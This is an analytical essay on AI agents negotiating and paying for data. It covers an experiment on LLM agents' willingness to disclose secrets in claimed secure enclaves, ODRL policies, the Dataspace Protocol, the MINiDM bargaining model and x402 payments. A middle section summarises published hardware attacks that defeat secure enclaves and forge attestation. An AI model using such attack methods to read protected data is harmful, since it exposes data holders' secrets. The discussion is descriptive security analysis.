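A secure enclave is useless if the seller's agent will not talk in it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, came to this problem by accident. They first tried the idea on an app that matches people by their private profiles, but the profiles varied too much to score the results reliably. They then switched to AI Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which, according to Every, language models play the seven great powers of Europe in 1901.

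In Diplomacy, the secrets are the players' planned moves. Bottazzi and Park expected players to form more alliances if failed negotiations left no trace. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. The paper gives no figures for this trial, so the size of the effect is unclear. The researchers suspected that the models did not believe, or did not understand, that their messages were safe.

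In one experiment, a language model played an inventor's agent and received a single message from a buyer's agent asking for the full technical details of an invention. The researchers ran each combination of 10 models, 10 inventions and four conditions five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (disclosed nothing) to 1 (disclosed everything).

| Condition | Mean disclosure | Lowest model | Highest model |
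|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 0.303 | MiniMax M2.5, 0.153 | GPT-4o, 0.629 |
| Enclave claimed, no way to check | 0.445 | Grok 3, 0.176 | GPT-5.2, 0.894 |
| Enclave claimed, attestation passes | 0.468 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.163 | GPT-5.2, 0.926 |
| Enclave claimed, attestation fails | 0.091 | Grok 4, 0.004 | GPT-5.2, 0.437 |

All ten models disclosed less when attestation failed than when they had the claim alone. When attestation passed, seven models disclosed more than they had on the claim alone, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rising from 0.237 to 0.640. The other three disclosed less, and GPT-4o fell from 0.750 to 0.219. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models reliably detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

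The results can also be read somewhat more favorably. The two attestation conditions give the cleanest comparison because they used identical prompts and differed only in the result of the check. All ten models disclosed more when the check passed than when it failed, and nearly all disclosed at least twice as much. Comparing a passing check with an unchecked claim is less clean, because the passing condition adds both the result and an instruction to run a check before replying. At least half of GPT-4o's replies after a passing check scored zero. Perhaps the extra step disrupted its answers, rather than the passing result reducing disclosure.

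The experiment does not show that a buyer could get the details simply by writing that the conversation was safe. The agent received that claim in its own instructions, not from the buyer. Also, in the condition with no enclave, the prompt included a warning that messages might leak, so the effect of the claim alone was measured against that warning rather than against a prompt that didn't mention leaks.

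The setup had other limits. It used no enclave or real attestation, and each agent sent only one reply, whereas a sensible negotiator might save some details for later. All the prompts summarised the NDAI theory, including the warning that real enclaves are imperfect, and instructed the agent to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks, so some of the agents' caution may have come from following the prompt. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the ten models tested. Bottazzi and Park point out that a test in a real enclave would be difficult, because the enclave would hide the replies they wanted to score.

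The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the study and has an interest in making such agents work. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a programme of nearly £50 million on agents that coordinate, negotiate and verify on people's behalf. The study's results were nonetheless unfavourable to the idea it tested.

A laboratory could avoid some of the problem by having ordinary software, rather than the language model, verify the enclave. The software would check the signature, compare the two fingerprints, and withhold the measurements until the check passed, so the agent would never hold the secret in an unverified place. The agent would still have to be willing to disclose the secret in a verified enclave, and the experiment gives reason to test each model for that beforehand. GPT-5.2 would have disclosed most of the secret in a safe enclave, but it also gave away nearly half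 of it after a failed check.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

The NDAI theorem assumes that the enclave works for any secret below the threshold. Since late 2025, researchers have published several ways to defeat enclaves, some of which require brief physical access to the server. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security specialist Schneier (2025) describes TEE.fail, which combines a small, cheap device attached to the server's memory with control of the operating system. It defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly this kind of physical access.

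*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in Intel's and AMD's server enclaves, which encrypt their memory but do not check that it is current. An attacker can therefore make an enclave keep using old data. On Intel's newer system, the researchers could also forge attestation. The attack device costs under $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is possible.

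Other attacks need no physical access, only control of the host's software. A flaw disclosed in April 2026 let a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*). XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another way to get the same result. AMD released firmware for Mior in August but did not plan to give server makers a further update until December, according to The Hacker News. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to use software alone to extract a root secret that attestation relies on in AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

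Attestation also doesn't prove where the program is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showing that an attacker could let a client check a genuine enclave and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected systems already in use, including one that Meta built for WhatsApp.

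Forged attestation is the most serious of these problems for the NDAI model, because a machine that the attacker could read would pass the laboratory's check. The theory's ideal agent would then disclose everything, whereas the models in Bottazzi and Park's experiment, which were hesitant to disclose, would reveal less.

These attacks also weaken the threshold. Its formula treats the enclaves as independent, but enclaves at three cloud companies that use the same AMD processor share its flaws. An attacker who could open all three as easily as one would face a limit closer to the $1.1 million for a single enclave than the $11.2 million for three. The limit would also drop, to about $0.9 million, if an attack left so few traces that the chance of detection at each of the three enclaves fell from 10% to 1%. Using processors from different makers would help with a flaw that only AMD has, but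 TEE.fail and DDRop both affect Intel and AMD.

The alloy measurements are worth $60,000, which is still below either limit. But the formula applies to providers with a business to lose. If the alloy company hosted the enclave on its own server, it would have physical access and a reason to cheat, since stealing the data would save it the $40,000 price. The laboratory should therefore insist on a neutral host. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding "proof of cloud", evidence that the machine is in a cloud company's data centre, where the buyer cannot touch it. The diversion attacks suggest that the laboratory would also need to be sure its connection ended at that machine.

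The threshold depends on what a thief could earn from the data. Patient records would need a larger margin because stolen blood results might sell for little but do great harm to the patients.

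## Exchanging offers in machine-readable terms

Two agents that want to bargain have to write their offers in a form that both sides' software can read. If the alloy company's agent e-mailed the laboratory to ask for the measurements "for research", the two sides might later disagree about whether designing a ship's propeller counts as research, and the laboratory's software could not reliably check the request against its rules. Data spaces therefore use structured policies, in which most terms come from published lists.

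### From a sentence to a usage policy

Suppose the laboratory's condition for releasing its table is "academic research only, one year, no resharing". A usage policy for this is usually written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018. An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each names an action, such as using or distributing a file, and can include constraints that compare a property, such as the date or purpose, with a set value.

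ODRL has no list of purposes of its own. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which a W3C community group maintains, supplies one. It was designed for personal data, but many of its purposes suit alloys just as well. The purposes form a hierarchy, in which "academic research" and "commercial research" are both kinds of "research and development". Shortened a little, the laboratory's policy looks like this:

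```
{
  "@type": "Offer",
  "assigner": "university",
  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "permission": [{
    "target": "corrosion-table",
    "action": "use",
    "constraint": [
      { "leftOperand": "purpose",
        "operator": "isA",
        "rightOperand": "dpv:AcademicResearch" },
      { "leftOperand": "dateTime",
        "operator": "lteq",
        "rightOperand": "2027-12-31" }
    ]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{
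    "target": "corrosion-table",
    "action": "distribute"
  }]
}
```

The permission lets the recipient use the table for academic research until the end of 2027. Giving an end date instead of "one year" avoids an argument about whether the year starts at signing or at the first download. The prohibition bars the recipient from supplying the table to third parties.

The "conflict" line is easy to forget. In ODRL, "use" includes "distribute", so permitting the first while prohibiting the second is a contradiction. The line resolves it by giving the prohibition precedence. ODRL otherwise treats a contradictory policy as void, and a laboratory that only wanted to prevent resharing would have made no valid offer.

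To charge for the data, the laboratory would add a duty to pay a stated amount. The alloy company still could not accept the policy, because it wants the data for commercial research. It could look elsewhere or send back a policy with a different purpose.

### The states of a negotiation

The Dataspace Protocol sets out which messages the two sides may send and in what order. It tracks each negotiation as a series of states. In the alloy case, with amounts in thousands of dollars, they might go like this:

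1. Requested. The company's agent asks for the table and proposes its own policy: commercial research, two years, a price of 25.
2. Offered. The laboratory replies with a different policy: commercial research, one year, a price of 45. The company can answer with a new request, which returns the negotiation to the first state, and the two sides can go back and forth like this many times.
3. Accepted. The company accepts the laboratory's latest offer.
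4. Agreed. The laboratory sends an agreement containing the final policy. If it had liked the company's request, it could have skipped straight to this state.
5. Verified. The company confirms that it has checked the agreement.
6. Finalised. The laboratory confirms in turn, and the company can now get the data.

Either side can move the negotiation to a seventh state, terminated, at any point before it is finalised. The laboratory can also start the negotiation by sending an offer.

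Only the data holder can issue the agreement, so the laboratory could still back out after the company had accepted its price of 45. Contract law would determine whether the laboratory then owed the company anything, because the protocol only records what each side sent.

The protocol also gives no guidance on what to offer. An agent could ask for 45 in one round and 55 in the next without breaking any rule. Each side needs its own method for choosing and judging offers, and it can keep that method secret.

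The protocol is close to becoming an international standard. When Turkmayali described its status in July 2026, it was a draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 26450, at the stage when national standards bodies vote and comment. IDSA lists a companion protocol, used to check organisations' identity and credentials, as draft 26451. *IDSA Rulebook* (Steinbuss, 2026) explains that the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, governs the development of both protocols, and that its working group supports ISO's faster route for adopting specifications written elsewhere. Developers can already use the Eclipse Dataspace Components, a reference implementation of the two protocols.

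The file travels separately from these messages. Turkmayali describes a control plane, which handles identity, negotiation and policy decisions, and a data plane, which carries the data and allows agents to use their own tools. The laboratory could therefore let visiting agents use new software to query its table without changing how it negotiates.

In 2024, UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body for trade procedures, published a comparable standard for negotiating purchases of goods electronically, based on a project that NEC had proposed. It replaces e-mails, phone calls and faxes about quantities, dates and prices with structured messages that a person or a program can send. Buying a part involves fewer terms than buying data, because the seller rarely needs to control what the buyer does with the part.

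### How MINiDM scores an offer

MINiDM, the simulated system from Gheisari and colleagues, adds a bargaining method to the same sequence of states. Its agents, which follow formulas and are not language models, bargain over the six terms described earlier, from the choice of data to the price.

Each agent first converts every term into a score x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best it could hope for. It also gives each term a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The value of an offer is then

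U = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ.

Suppose the laboratory cares about three terms and gives price a weight of 0.5, duration 0.2 and purpose 0.3. It scores price on a scale from 0 at 20 thousand dollars, its minimum, to 1 at 60 thousand. The company offers 44 thousand, which scores 0.6, on terms whose duration scores 0.5 and whose purpose scores 0.8. The offer is worth

0.6^0.5 × 0.5^0.2 × 0.8^0.3 ≈ 0.63.

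The company then offers to narrow the purpose to exactly what the laboratory wants if the price drops to 40 thousand. The narrower purpose raises that score to 1, and the lower price scores 0.5. The offer is worth about 0.62, so the laboratory's agent would turn it down. The agent would accept the narrower purpose at 41 thousand.

Adding the weighted scores would have reversed the ranking, giving the first offer 0.64 and the second 0.65. Multiplying them ranks the first offer higher because its scores are more even. Gheisari and colleagues chose multiplication so that agents would avoid deals that badly compromise one term.

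If any term scores zero, the whole offer is worth zero, but a score just above zero doesn't rule the offer out. If duration scored 0.01 and every other term scored 1, the offer would still be worth about 0.40, because duration has a weight of only 0.2. A laboratory with a firm limit should therefore set it separately from the scores. MINiDM allows this, for example by letting the data holder mark columns of a table as non-negotiable.

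The scores for purpose are harder to justify than the scores for price. MINiDM bases them on a term's place in the DPV hierarchy, so "research and development" gets more weight than "commercial research" because it is more general. Academic and commercial research are at the same level, but the laboratory may feel very differently about them, so someone would have to adjust the scores to reflect the laboratory's preferences.

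### Concessions, checks and signatures

MINiDM requires an agent's counter-offer to be better for the agent than the other side's last offer, worse for it than its own previous offer, and within limits set in advance. If the laboratory last asked for 50 and the company last offered 30, the laboratory's next price must be between 30 and 50. The laboratory can also keep its price at 50 and concede on duration or purpose instead.

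Each agent also tries to move closer to the best offer it has received so far, rather than just the latest one. If the company once offered a good price with a purpose the laboratory disliked, the laboratory can return to that price several rounds later.

The software checks each offer against the policies before sending it. If the company asks to redistribute the table and the laboratory prohibits this, the agent looks for a permitted alternative, such as a less sensitive action. Legal duties take priority over negotiable terms. For personal data, the software rejects any offer that lacks a legal basis, and it either refuses requests for too much data or offers a smaller subset.

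These checks can only test what an offer declares, so they still depend on a hospital having described its patients' consent correctly.

Once the agents agree, they sign the terms digitally and enter them in a registry designed to make later changes detectable. This is meant to give both sides proof of what they agreed without the cost of running a contract on a blockchain. The data holder and the requester still finalise the contract themselves. The experiments did not test the registry, and a signature cannot show that the company later kept its promise.

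### The test against simpler methods

Gheisari and colleagues compared MINiDM with two older methods: a take-it-or-leave-it offer and monotonic concession, in which each side gives way step by step and considers only the current state of the talks. One agent represented a data holder and another a requester, and they negotiated over a public dataset about a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. The researchers ran each experiment 100 times, with limits of 50, 100 or 200 rounds, and varied how far the two sides' preferences overlapped.

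| | Take-it-or-leave-it | Monotonic concession | MINiDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Fewest, above all at 10–50% overlap | In between | Most at 70–90% overlap; drops sharply at low overlap |
| Balance of gains | Strongly favours the data holder | In between | Nearly equal at 90% overlap; often favours the data holder at low overlap |
| Speed | One step | Faster than MINiDM | Slowest |

MINiDM therefore did best when the two sides already wanted similar things. When they did not, a poor score on one term lowered the score of the whole offer, and agreements became much rarer. This is a serious weakness, because two sides that mostly agree have less need of a negotiating system than sides like the laboratory and the alloy company, which disagree about purpose, publication and price.

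Monotonic concession reached agreement faster than MINiDM in Gheisari and colleagues' results, although they conclude that MINiDM reduces delays and outperforms both alternatives. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the more defensible argument that the extra time is worth it for fairer and more frequent agreements. They also found that the computation MINiDM needs grows faster than linearly with the number of terms.

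The measure of fairness needs some care too. It is

1 − |data holder's value − requester's value| / larger value.

Values of 0.8 and 0.6 give a fairness of 0.75. Values of 0.3 and 0.3 give a perfect 1, although both sides would prefer the first deal. A method can therefore score higher on fairness while leaving both sides worse off, so the fairness results mean little without the values.

The test used two agents, fixed weights and a single dataset, so it can't show how MINiDM would perform with rival buyers or with a laboratory that changes its priorities halfway through. Gheisari and colleagues also leave incomplete information to future work. In the alloy case, the company doesn't know the least the laboratory would accept, and neither side is sure what the data is worth. The test therefore leaves out much of what makes data hard to bargain over.

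### Whether the agents must reach a good deal

Gheisari and colleagues also offer a proof that MINiDM's agents end up at a Nash equilibrium and on the efficient frontier. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The efficient frontier is the set of deals that cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off. The proof has gaps, though a sound one would be a strong reason to trust the system.

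The proof that the offers converge uses Stefan Banach's theorem about contractions. A contraction is a rule that shrinks the distance to some fixed point by at least a constant proportion, such as half, at every step. The paper says that MINiDM's rule is a contraction because the range of possible offers is bounded and the agents' changes are restricted. But the proof assumes this rather than showing it, since an agent could meet both conditions by making ever smaller changes within the bounds and still not approach the fixed point.

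Even a true contraction would not guarantee a deal. Suppose the laboratory asks for 50, then 45, then 42.5, and keeps halving its concessions, so its price approaches 40. The company offers 20, then 25, then 27.5, and approaches 30. Both sequences are contractions, and every offer obeys MINiDM's three rules. Any price from 20 to 60 would benefit both sides, but the gap between their offers never falls below 10.

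The argument about the efficient frontier has a similar problem. It relies on the distance to the frontier never growing from one round to the next. Since a distance cannot be negative, it must then settle at some value, but that value need not be zero. Distances of 0.30, 0.25, 0.225 and so on could keep falling forever without going below 0.20. The paper cites a theorem by Willard Zangwill to close this gap, but one of the conditions listed in the paper is that the agents' decisions move towards an optimal solution, which is again the conclusion to be proved.

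The paper's equation for an efficient deal also includes only one set of weights. A test of efficiency needs both sides' weights, because whether the laboratory and the company could both gain by trading a lower price for an embargo depends on how much each values the two terms.

The experiments suggest that MINiDM often reaches balanced deals when preferences overlap. But a laboratory should set a deadline and a minimum concession rather than rely on the theorem.

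### What NEC and EverySense measured

The pilot by NEC and EverySense Japan would be better evidence than a simulation, because it is supposed to have involved agents trading data. But IDSA's figures for it, about 80 seconds and 95%, are the same as those NEC gives for its trial with parts suppliers.

Morinaga (森永, 2026), in *エージェント経済圏の勃興* ("The Rise of the Agent Economy"), provides a more detailed version. Satoshi Morinaga is a senior researcher at NEC, and his slides report a test in which the buyer's side used a negotiating AI:

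| Who asked to negotiate | Goods | Time to agreement | Agreed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Peripherals | 33 seconds | 3 of 3 |
| Seller | Electronic parts | 4 minutes 49 seconds | 18 of 21 |
| Buyer | Peripherals | 1 minute 53 seconds | 17 of 21 |
| Buyer | Electronic parts | 38 seconds | 95 of 95 |
| All | | 1 minute 17 seconds | 133 of 140 |

The slides do not name the trial, but 77 seconds and 95% match the figures reported for both the pilot and the parts trial. The slides also show that one group raised the overall success rate. Negotiations succeeded in all 95 cases where the buyer asked to negotiate over electronic parts, compared with 84% of the other 45.

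In the slides, Morinaga describes today's manual negotiation over data-sharing terms as expensive and a serious bottleneck for data spaces, and proposes to automate it. The slides give no success rate or times for data. Neither NEC nor EverySense appears to have published measurements from the data pilot, so the 80 seconds and 95% in IDSA's account most likely come from the parts trial. The pilot may well have shown that two agents can agree on terms for data, but there is no public evidence of how often or how quickly they do so.

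The results for parts would probably not carry over to data unchanged. That trial dealt with delivery dates and quantities, which are numbers both sides can easily compare. Morinaga's list of terms for data includes the sample size, the purpose, the period of use, and whether the buyer may copy the data, resell it or take it off the premises. Compromise is harder on a yes-or-no question such as resale.

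One of the plans closely resembles the alloy case. It describes a market where materials developers would make deals with simulation services, contract laboratories and holders of materials data. A developer could request new experiments as well as existing results.

### A trial market in data without bargaining

Data Society Alliance's *データ利用権取引市場について* ("On the Market in Data Usage Rights", 2026) provides some evidence from Japan about what happens when traders of data can't revise their offers. It reports on a mock exchange where 24 people from eight companies, including NEC, acted as brokers. They issued 795 units of rights to use 14 datasets and traded them like shares. They used dummy data and no real money, and no AI agents negotiated.

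Only 56 units, or 7%, were traded. Brokers could not change an order's price or withdraw the order after placing it, and the Alliance suspects this kept trading low. Participants asked for a way to change prices.

The published figures allow a rough check on that explanation. Four datasets ended with both sell and buy orders unfilled, presumably because buyers bid less than sellers asked. Matching all of these orders would have added 61 trades and roughly doubled the total. Bargaining might therefore have helped a good deal, but most of the units would still have gone unsold, because the brokers never put 573 of the 795 up for sale. Seven datasets had no sellers, although buyers placed orders for five of them.

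Participants also found it hard to judge a fair price, they said, partly because the data was not real. The trial therefore gives better evidence about the mechanics of trading than about how companies would value data they needed. A better way to exchange offers is also of little use to a requester if the data holder never makes an offer.

### Roles for agents in a data space

Turkmayali expects several agents to share the work around a negotiation, and lists seven roles. For the alloy company they might look like this:

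- A discovery agent keeps searching the data space's catalogue for corrosion data.
- A data-gap analysis agent compares what the company has with what is available, and works out which alloys it still needs.
- A negotiation agent exchanges policies and prices with the laboratory, and a person approves the final agreement.
- A cataloguing and curation agent improves the descriptions of the data so that others can find it.
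- A conformity and compliance agent checks offers against credentials and regulations.
- A provenance and observability agent traces where the data came from and monitors how people and programs use it.
- A matchmaking agent brings suppliers and buyers together.

Each agent relies on the output of the one before it. If the data-gap agent wrongly concludes that the company already has measurements for nickel alloys, the negotiation agent may get good terms for the wrong part of the data table. However, splitting the work also lets a conformity agent stop a deal that the negotiation agent would have accepted too readily.

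Most of these agents would serve one organisation, but a matchmaking agent deals with both sides. A marketplace that runs the agent and earns a commission on each sale has a reason to recommend deals that are likely to close rather than those that suit the company best. The company would need to know who pays for the agent.

Turkmayali's rule of thumb for dividing the work is that the model proposes, a knowledge engine checks, a policy engine authorises, the data space records and a person stays accountable. The rule treats trust as the product of these factors, so trust falls to zero if any one is missing. Nobody has put numbers on the factors, so the rule serves only as a guide for designers.

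The Dataspace Protocol leaves room for human approval. Someone at the company could approve the deal before the agent accepts it, and someone at the university could do so before the laboratory issues the agreement. These approvals would slow the process, which matters little for a single dataset but a great deal for an agent that needs hundreds of small ones.

### What a policy language cannot express

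Some terms that matter to scientists are hard to express in ODRL. An ODRL policy can require the company to credit the laboratory, but deciding whether the laboratory's contribution deserves co-authorship takes human judgement. An embargo can end on a date or after an event, such as the publication of a doctoral student's thesis. The company's software would still need a way to check whether the thesis had been published, and a rule for whether a version with two chapters missing counts as publication.

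Published lists of purposes also don't settle borderline cases. If the alloy company pays a doctoral student at the university to design its alloy, the work could be academic research, commercial research or both. Two honest people could label it differently, and the software would tick a different box depending on the label.

Training a model raises a similar difficulty. The policy above bans distributing the corrosion table, but it does not settle whether the company would break that ban by selling a model trained on the table. The laboratory could add a rule about derived works. It would then have to say how much of the table a model may reproduce before the model counts as a copy, and ODRL has no standard term for that.

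A policy also judges actions mainly one at a time. Turkmayali warns that a permitted first step can lead to a forbidden later one. For example, the laboratory might let the company publish averages but not individual readings. If the company's agent publishes the average for all 400 alloys and then the average for 399 of them, it follows the policy each time, but anyone can then work out the reading for the missing alloy, which the policy was meant to protect.

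Even when ODRL can express a term, different programs may interpret it differently. The standard's instructions for evaluating a policy are largely in prose, so researchers have had to develop stricter definitions of what its rules mean. Gheisari and colleagues used an extended version of one such set of definitions to find conflicts. If the laboratory's software uses a different set, the two sides could sign the same policy and disagree about what it allows.

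The laboratory and the company might not even use the same vocabulary. Polleres and colleagues regard agreement on shared terms as one of the two main obstacles to linking data across organisations. A language model could translate between the two vocabularies, but the same researchers point out that such translations come with no guarantees and are hard to explain. A model that translated "non-commercial research" as "research" would remove the condition the laboratory cared about most.

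The other obstacle is control over sensitive data. Polleres and colleagues argue that using a language model makes the model and its provider a party to the data space, and that the space's rules can protect the data only as far as that party follows them. They favour combining language models with fixed rules that limit what an agent may do. In the alloy case, the model could read the laboratory's e-mails and suggest offers, while ordinary software blocked any offer that broke the company's policies, such as one with a forbidden purpose or a price above the limit. But the software would not detect that the model had misunderstood what the laboratory wanted.

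For a valuable dataset, the two sides would therefore probably attach an ordinary written contract to the policy. Lawyers can include words such as "reasonable" and "substantially similar", which software cannot evaluate but courts have long experience interpreting. The contract should also state whether it or the policy prevails if they conflict, because the agents will have negotiated the policy and the lawyers will have written the contract.

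## Posted prices for automated access

The alloy company and the university can afford to exchange offers and pay lawyers over a data table worth tens of thousands of dollars. A web page or a sensor reading may be worth a cent, less than the cost of a minute of anyone's time. Owners who want to charge machines for access this cheap usually post a price and let software collect it.

### How a machine pays

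Suppose the laboratory also sells live readings from corrosion sensors in a harbour for one cent each. It could use x402, an open payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. The protocol is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had existed for decades but was almost never used.

AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, sets out the exchange. For the harbour feed it would go like this:

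1. The company's agent requests a reading.
2. The laboratory's gate, a program in front of its server, replies with code 402, the price, the accepted currency and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet, which holds the keys to its money, signs an authorisation for one cent. The agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The gate checks the signature and the balance, then fetches the reading.
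5. A payment service called a facilitator transfers the money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
6. The agent receives the reading and a receipt.

Payment is in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. Cards would not work at this price. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which is 30 times the price of the reading.

Amazon's gate does not charge the agent if the server returns an error at the fourth step. Other sellers don't have to do the same. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that none of x402's three payment schemes has a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver, and that the simplest scheme makes payments irreversible. Amazon's rule covers only failed requests, so the agent would still pay for a wrong answer, such as a corrosion rate of zero from a broken sensor.

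The company would normally give the agent a spending limit. Cloudflare, a firm that protects websites and speeds up their traffic, plans to offer wallets with a total allowance, a list of approved sellers and a cap on each payment. According to InfoQ (2026), such limits apply to each payment separately and cannot account for relationships between payments. An agent could stay within all three limits and still buy the same reading from two sellers. According to Cloudflare's documentation, customers can so far reserve a name for a wallet but cannot put money in it.

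### What the payment proves

The buyer needs no account with the seller because, as Lohe, Ridgely and Papper write in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, "the payment itself is the credential". The signature proves that someone with the wallet's key authorised a one-cent payment, but not who that person is, which company the agent works for, or what the company will do with the reading.

A posted price is enough for harbour readings, which the laboratory would sell to anyone. A hospital could not sell blood results this way, because it has to know who will receive them and for what purpose. The laboratory might also want to know whether a buyer of its alloy table was a rival.

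A seller can ask for identity separately from payment. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, the operator of an agent or crawler publishes one key and signs each request with a matching secret key, so a gate can tell which operator sent it. IDSA's proposed credential for agents also declares a purpose. Lohe and colleagues expect many resources to require both an identity and a payment.

### From robots.txt to enforced gates

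For most of the web's history, site owners who objected to a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, could only ask it to stay away. Since 1994 they have done this with a text file called robots.txt, which an owner might use to ask a named crawler to stay out of a folder of corrosion data. Compliance is voluntary, and the 2022 internet standard for these files states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. The file has no field for a price, and its rules apply to crawlers by name, regardless of how their operators use the pages.

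Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group including Reddit and Yahoo launched in September 2025, lets a site owner link to a machine-readable licence from robots.txt. The owner can use the licence to allow search but not training, or to ask for payment per crawl or each time an AI system uses a page in an answer. A crawler can ignore the licence as easily as it can ignore robots.txt, so the owner still needs a way to block crawlers that don't comply.

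Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system that lets site owners charge crawlers a posted price, which the company opened as a private beta that July. The owner sets a single price per request for the whole site and chooses whether to admit each crawler free, charge it or block it. A crawler can state the most it will pay, but it pays the site's price if that is lower. Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator afterwards, so it requires signed requests to stop one operator from running up another's bill.

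In June 2026 AWS added payments to its firewall. Site owners can charge different prices for different parts of a site, kinds of bot and levels of verification, and can attach licence terms. In July Cloudflare opened a waiting list for its Monetization Gateway, which charges for web pages, datasets and software services. Cloudflare announced a closed beta on 30 September in *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026), which was still the newest post about payments on its blog on 22 November.

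A related product, Pay Per Use, went into beta the same day. AI companies offer a price for each use of a page, and publishers accept or decline. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* compares the two products.

| System | Status | Who sets the price | What the buyer pays for | Identity required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per crawl | Private beta from July 2025 | Site owner | Each page fetched | Yes |
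| Amazon's firewall | Available from June 2026 | Site owner | Each request | No, but it can affect the price |
| Monetization Gateway | Closed US beta from September 2026 | Seller | Each request | If the seller asks for it |
| Pay Per Use | Beta from September 2026 | AI company | Each use it reports | Yes |

Cloudflare has also changed its default settings. BrianFagioli (2026) reported on Slashdot, in *Cloudflare Pushes AI Companies To Pay For Publishers' Content*, that the company had announced that from 15 September new sites would by default allow search indexing but block AI training and AI agents on pages with advertisements. The alloy company's agent could still read a laboratory page without advertisements, but it could read pages with advertisements in a new trade magazine only if the magazine's owner changed the setting.

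### How much machines buy

Most x402 payments were probably not purchases. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, that known facilitators handled on the Base blockchain over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They then checked whether the money reached anyone outside the group of wallets it came from.

About 21% of the payments, accounting for 54% of the value, went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets that the researchers linked mainly by their source of funds. Only the remaining 15% went to anyone else. In one of the linked groups, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98% of what it received to the original funder.

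Inflating the number of x402 payments is cheap because facilitators pay the blockchain's fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. Anyone who wants x402 to look popular, or hopes for a reward linked to activity, therefore has little reason not to send money in circles.

Genuine demand is estimated at between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments shown to have reached independent sellers in the protocol's main catalogue. The catalogue had 25,163 listings on Base, but they pointed to only 811 payment recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 in total. The range is wide because some of the other money may have paid for unlisted private services.

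These figures cover payments for any online service, so sales of data would be smaller. They leave out pay per crawl, which Cloudflare bills for directly, and they end just before the Monetization Gateway was announced. According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare named four live uses of the Gateway, including a charge per web search and a charge per stock market signal, but neither of its September posts gave transaction counts or payouts. There is very little evidence that the gates earn much, though there is good evidence that they work technically.

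### Why sellers post a price

Posted prices are used mainly because they avoid the work of negotiating each deal. Cloudflare notes that without its gate, a publisher has to find the right person at an AI company and strike a one-off deal, which it calls an "insurmountable challenge" for those without scale and leverage. A posted price also protects a seller from a better negotiator, because an agent cannot negotiate a lower price with a firewall. In Anthropic's Project Deal, more capable agents got better prices.

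A seller can earn more by refusing to bargain, even when bargaining is free. Suppose ten buyers want the corrosion table, and each copy costs the laboratory $5,000. Three are alloy makers that would pay up to $60,000, and seven are universities that would pay up to $25,000. Assume that bargaining would split the gain from each sale equally between the laboratory and the buyer.

| Method | Price | Copies sold | Laboratory's total gain |
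|---|---|---|---|
| One high posted price | 60 | 3 | 165 |
| One low posted price | 25 | 10 | 200 |
| Bargaining with each buyer | 32.5 for alloy makers, 15 for universities | 10 | 152.5 |
| A posted price for each purpose | 60 for alloy makers, 25 for universities | 10 | 305 |

At a posted price of 25, the laboratory earns less from each alloy maker than it would by bargaining, but twice as much from each university. Posting a price works only if buyers believe it is final. The economists John Riley and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1983 that a seller who can commit to a price does best by quoting one and holding firm. Buyers can more easily believe that a price is final when it is posted at a gate than when it is e-mailed by a scientist who might change her mind.

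The single price can also hurt buyers. With five alloy makers and five universities, the laboratory would earn 275 at a price of 60 and 200 at a price of 25, so it would charge 60. The universities would go without the data, although each would have paid five times the cost of its copy.

### What a price per request leaves out

The laboratory would earn most by charging alloy makers and universities different prices, but a gate cannot easily tell them apart. Amazon's gate can charge a crawler that collects training data more than one that serves a search engine. But an agent working for a university and one working for an alloy maker may run on the same model and send identical requests. Licence terms could restrict the lower price to academic use, but the gate would not detect how the buyer later used the table.

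The number of requests is also a poor guide to how much a buyer benefits. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. He adds that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed. Charging for those visits would at least give operators a reason to stop making them.

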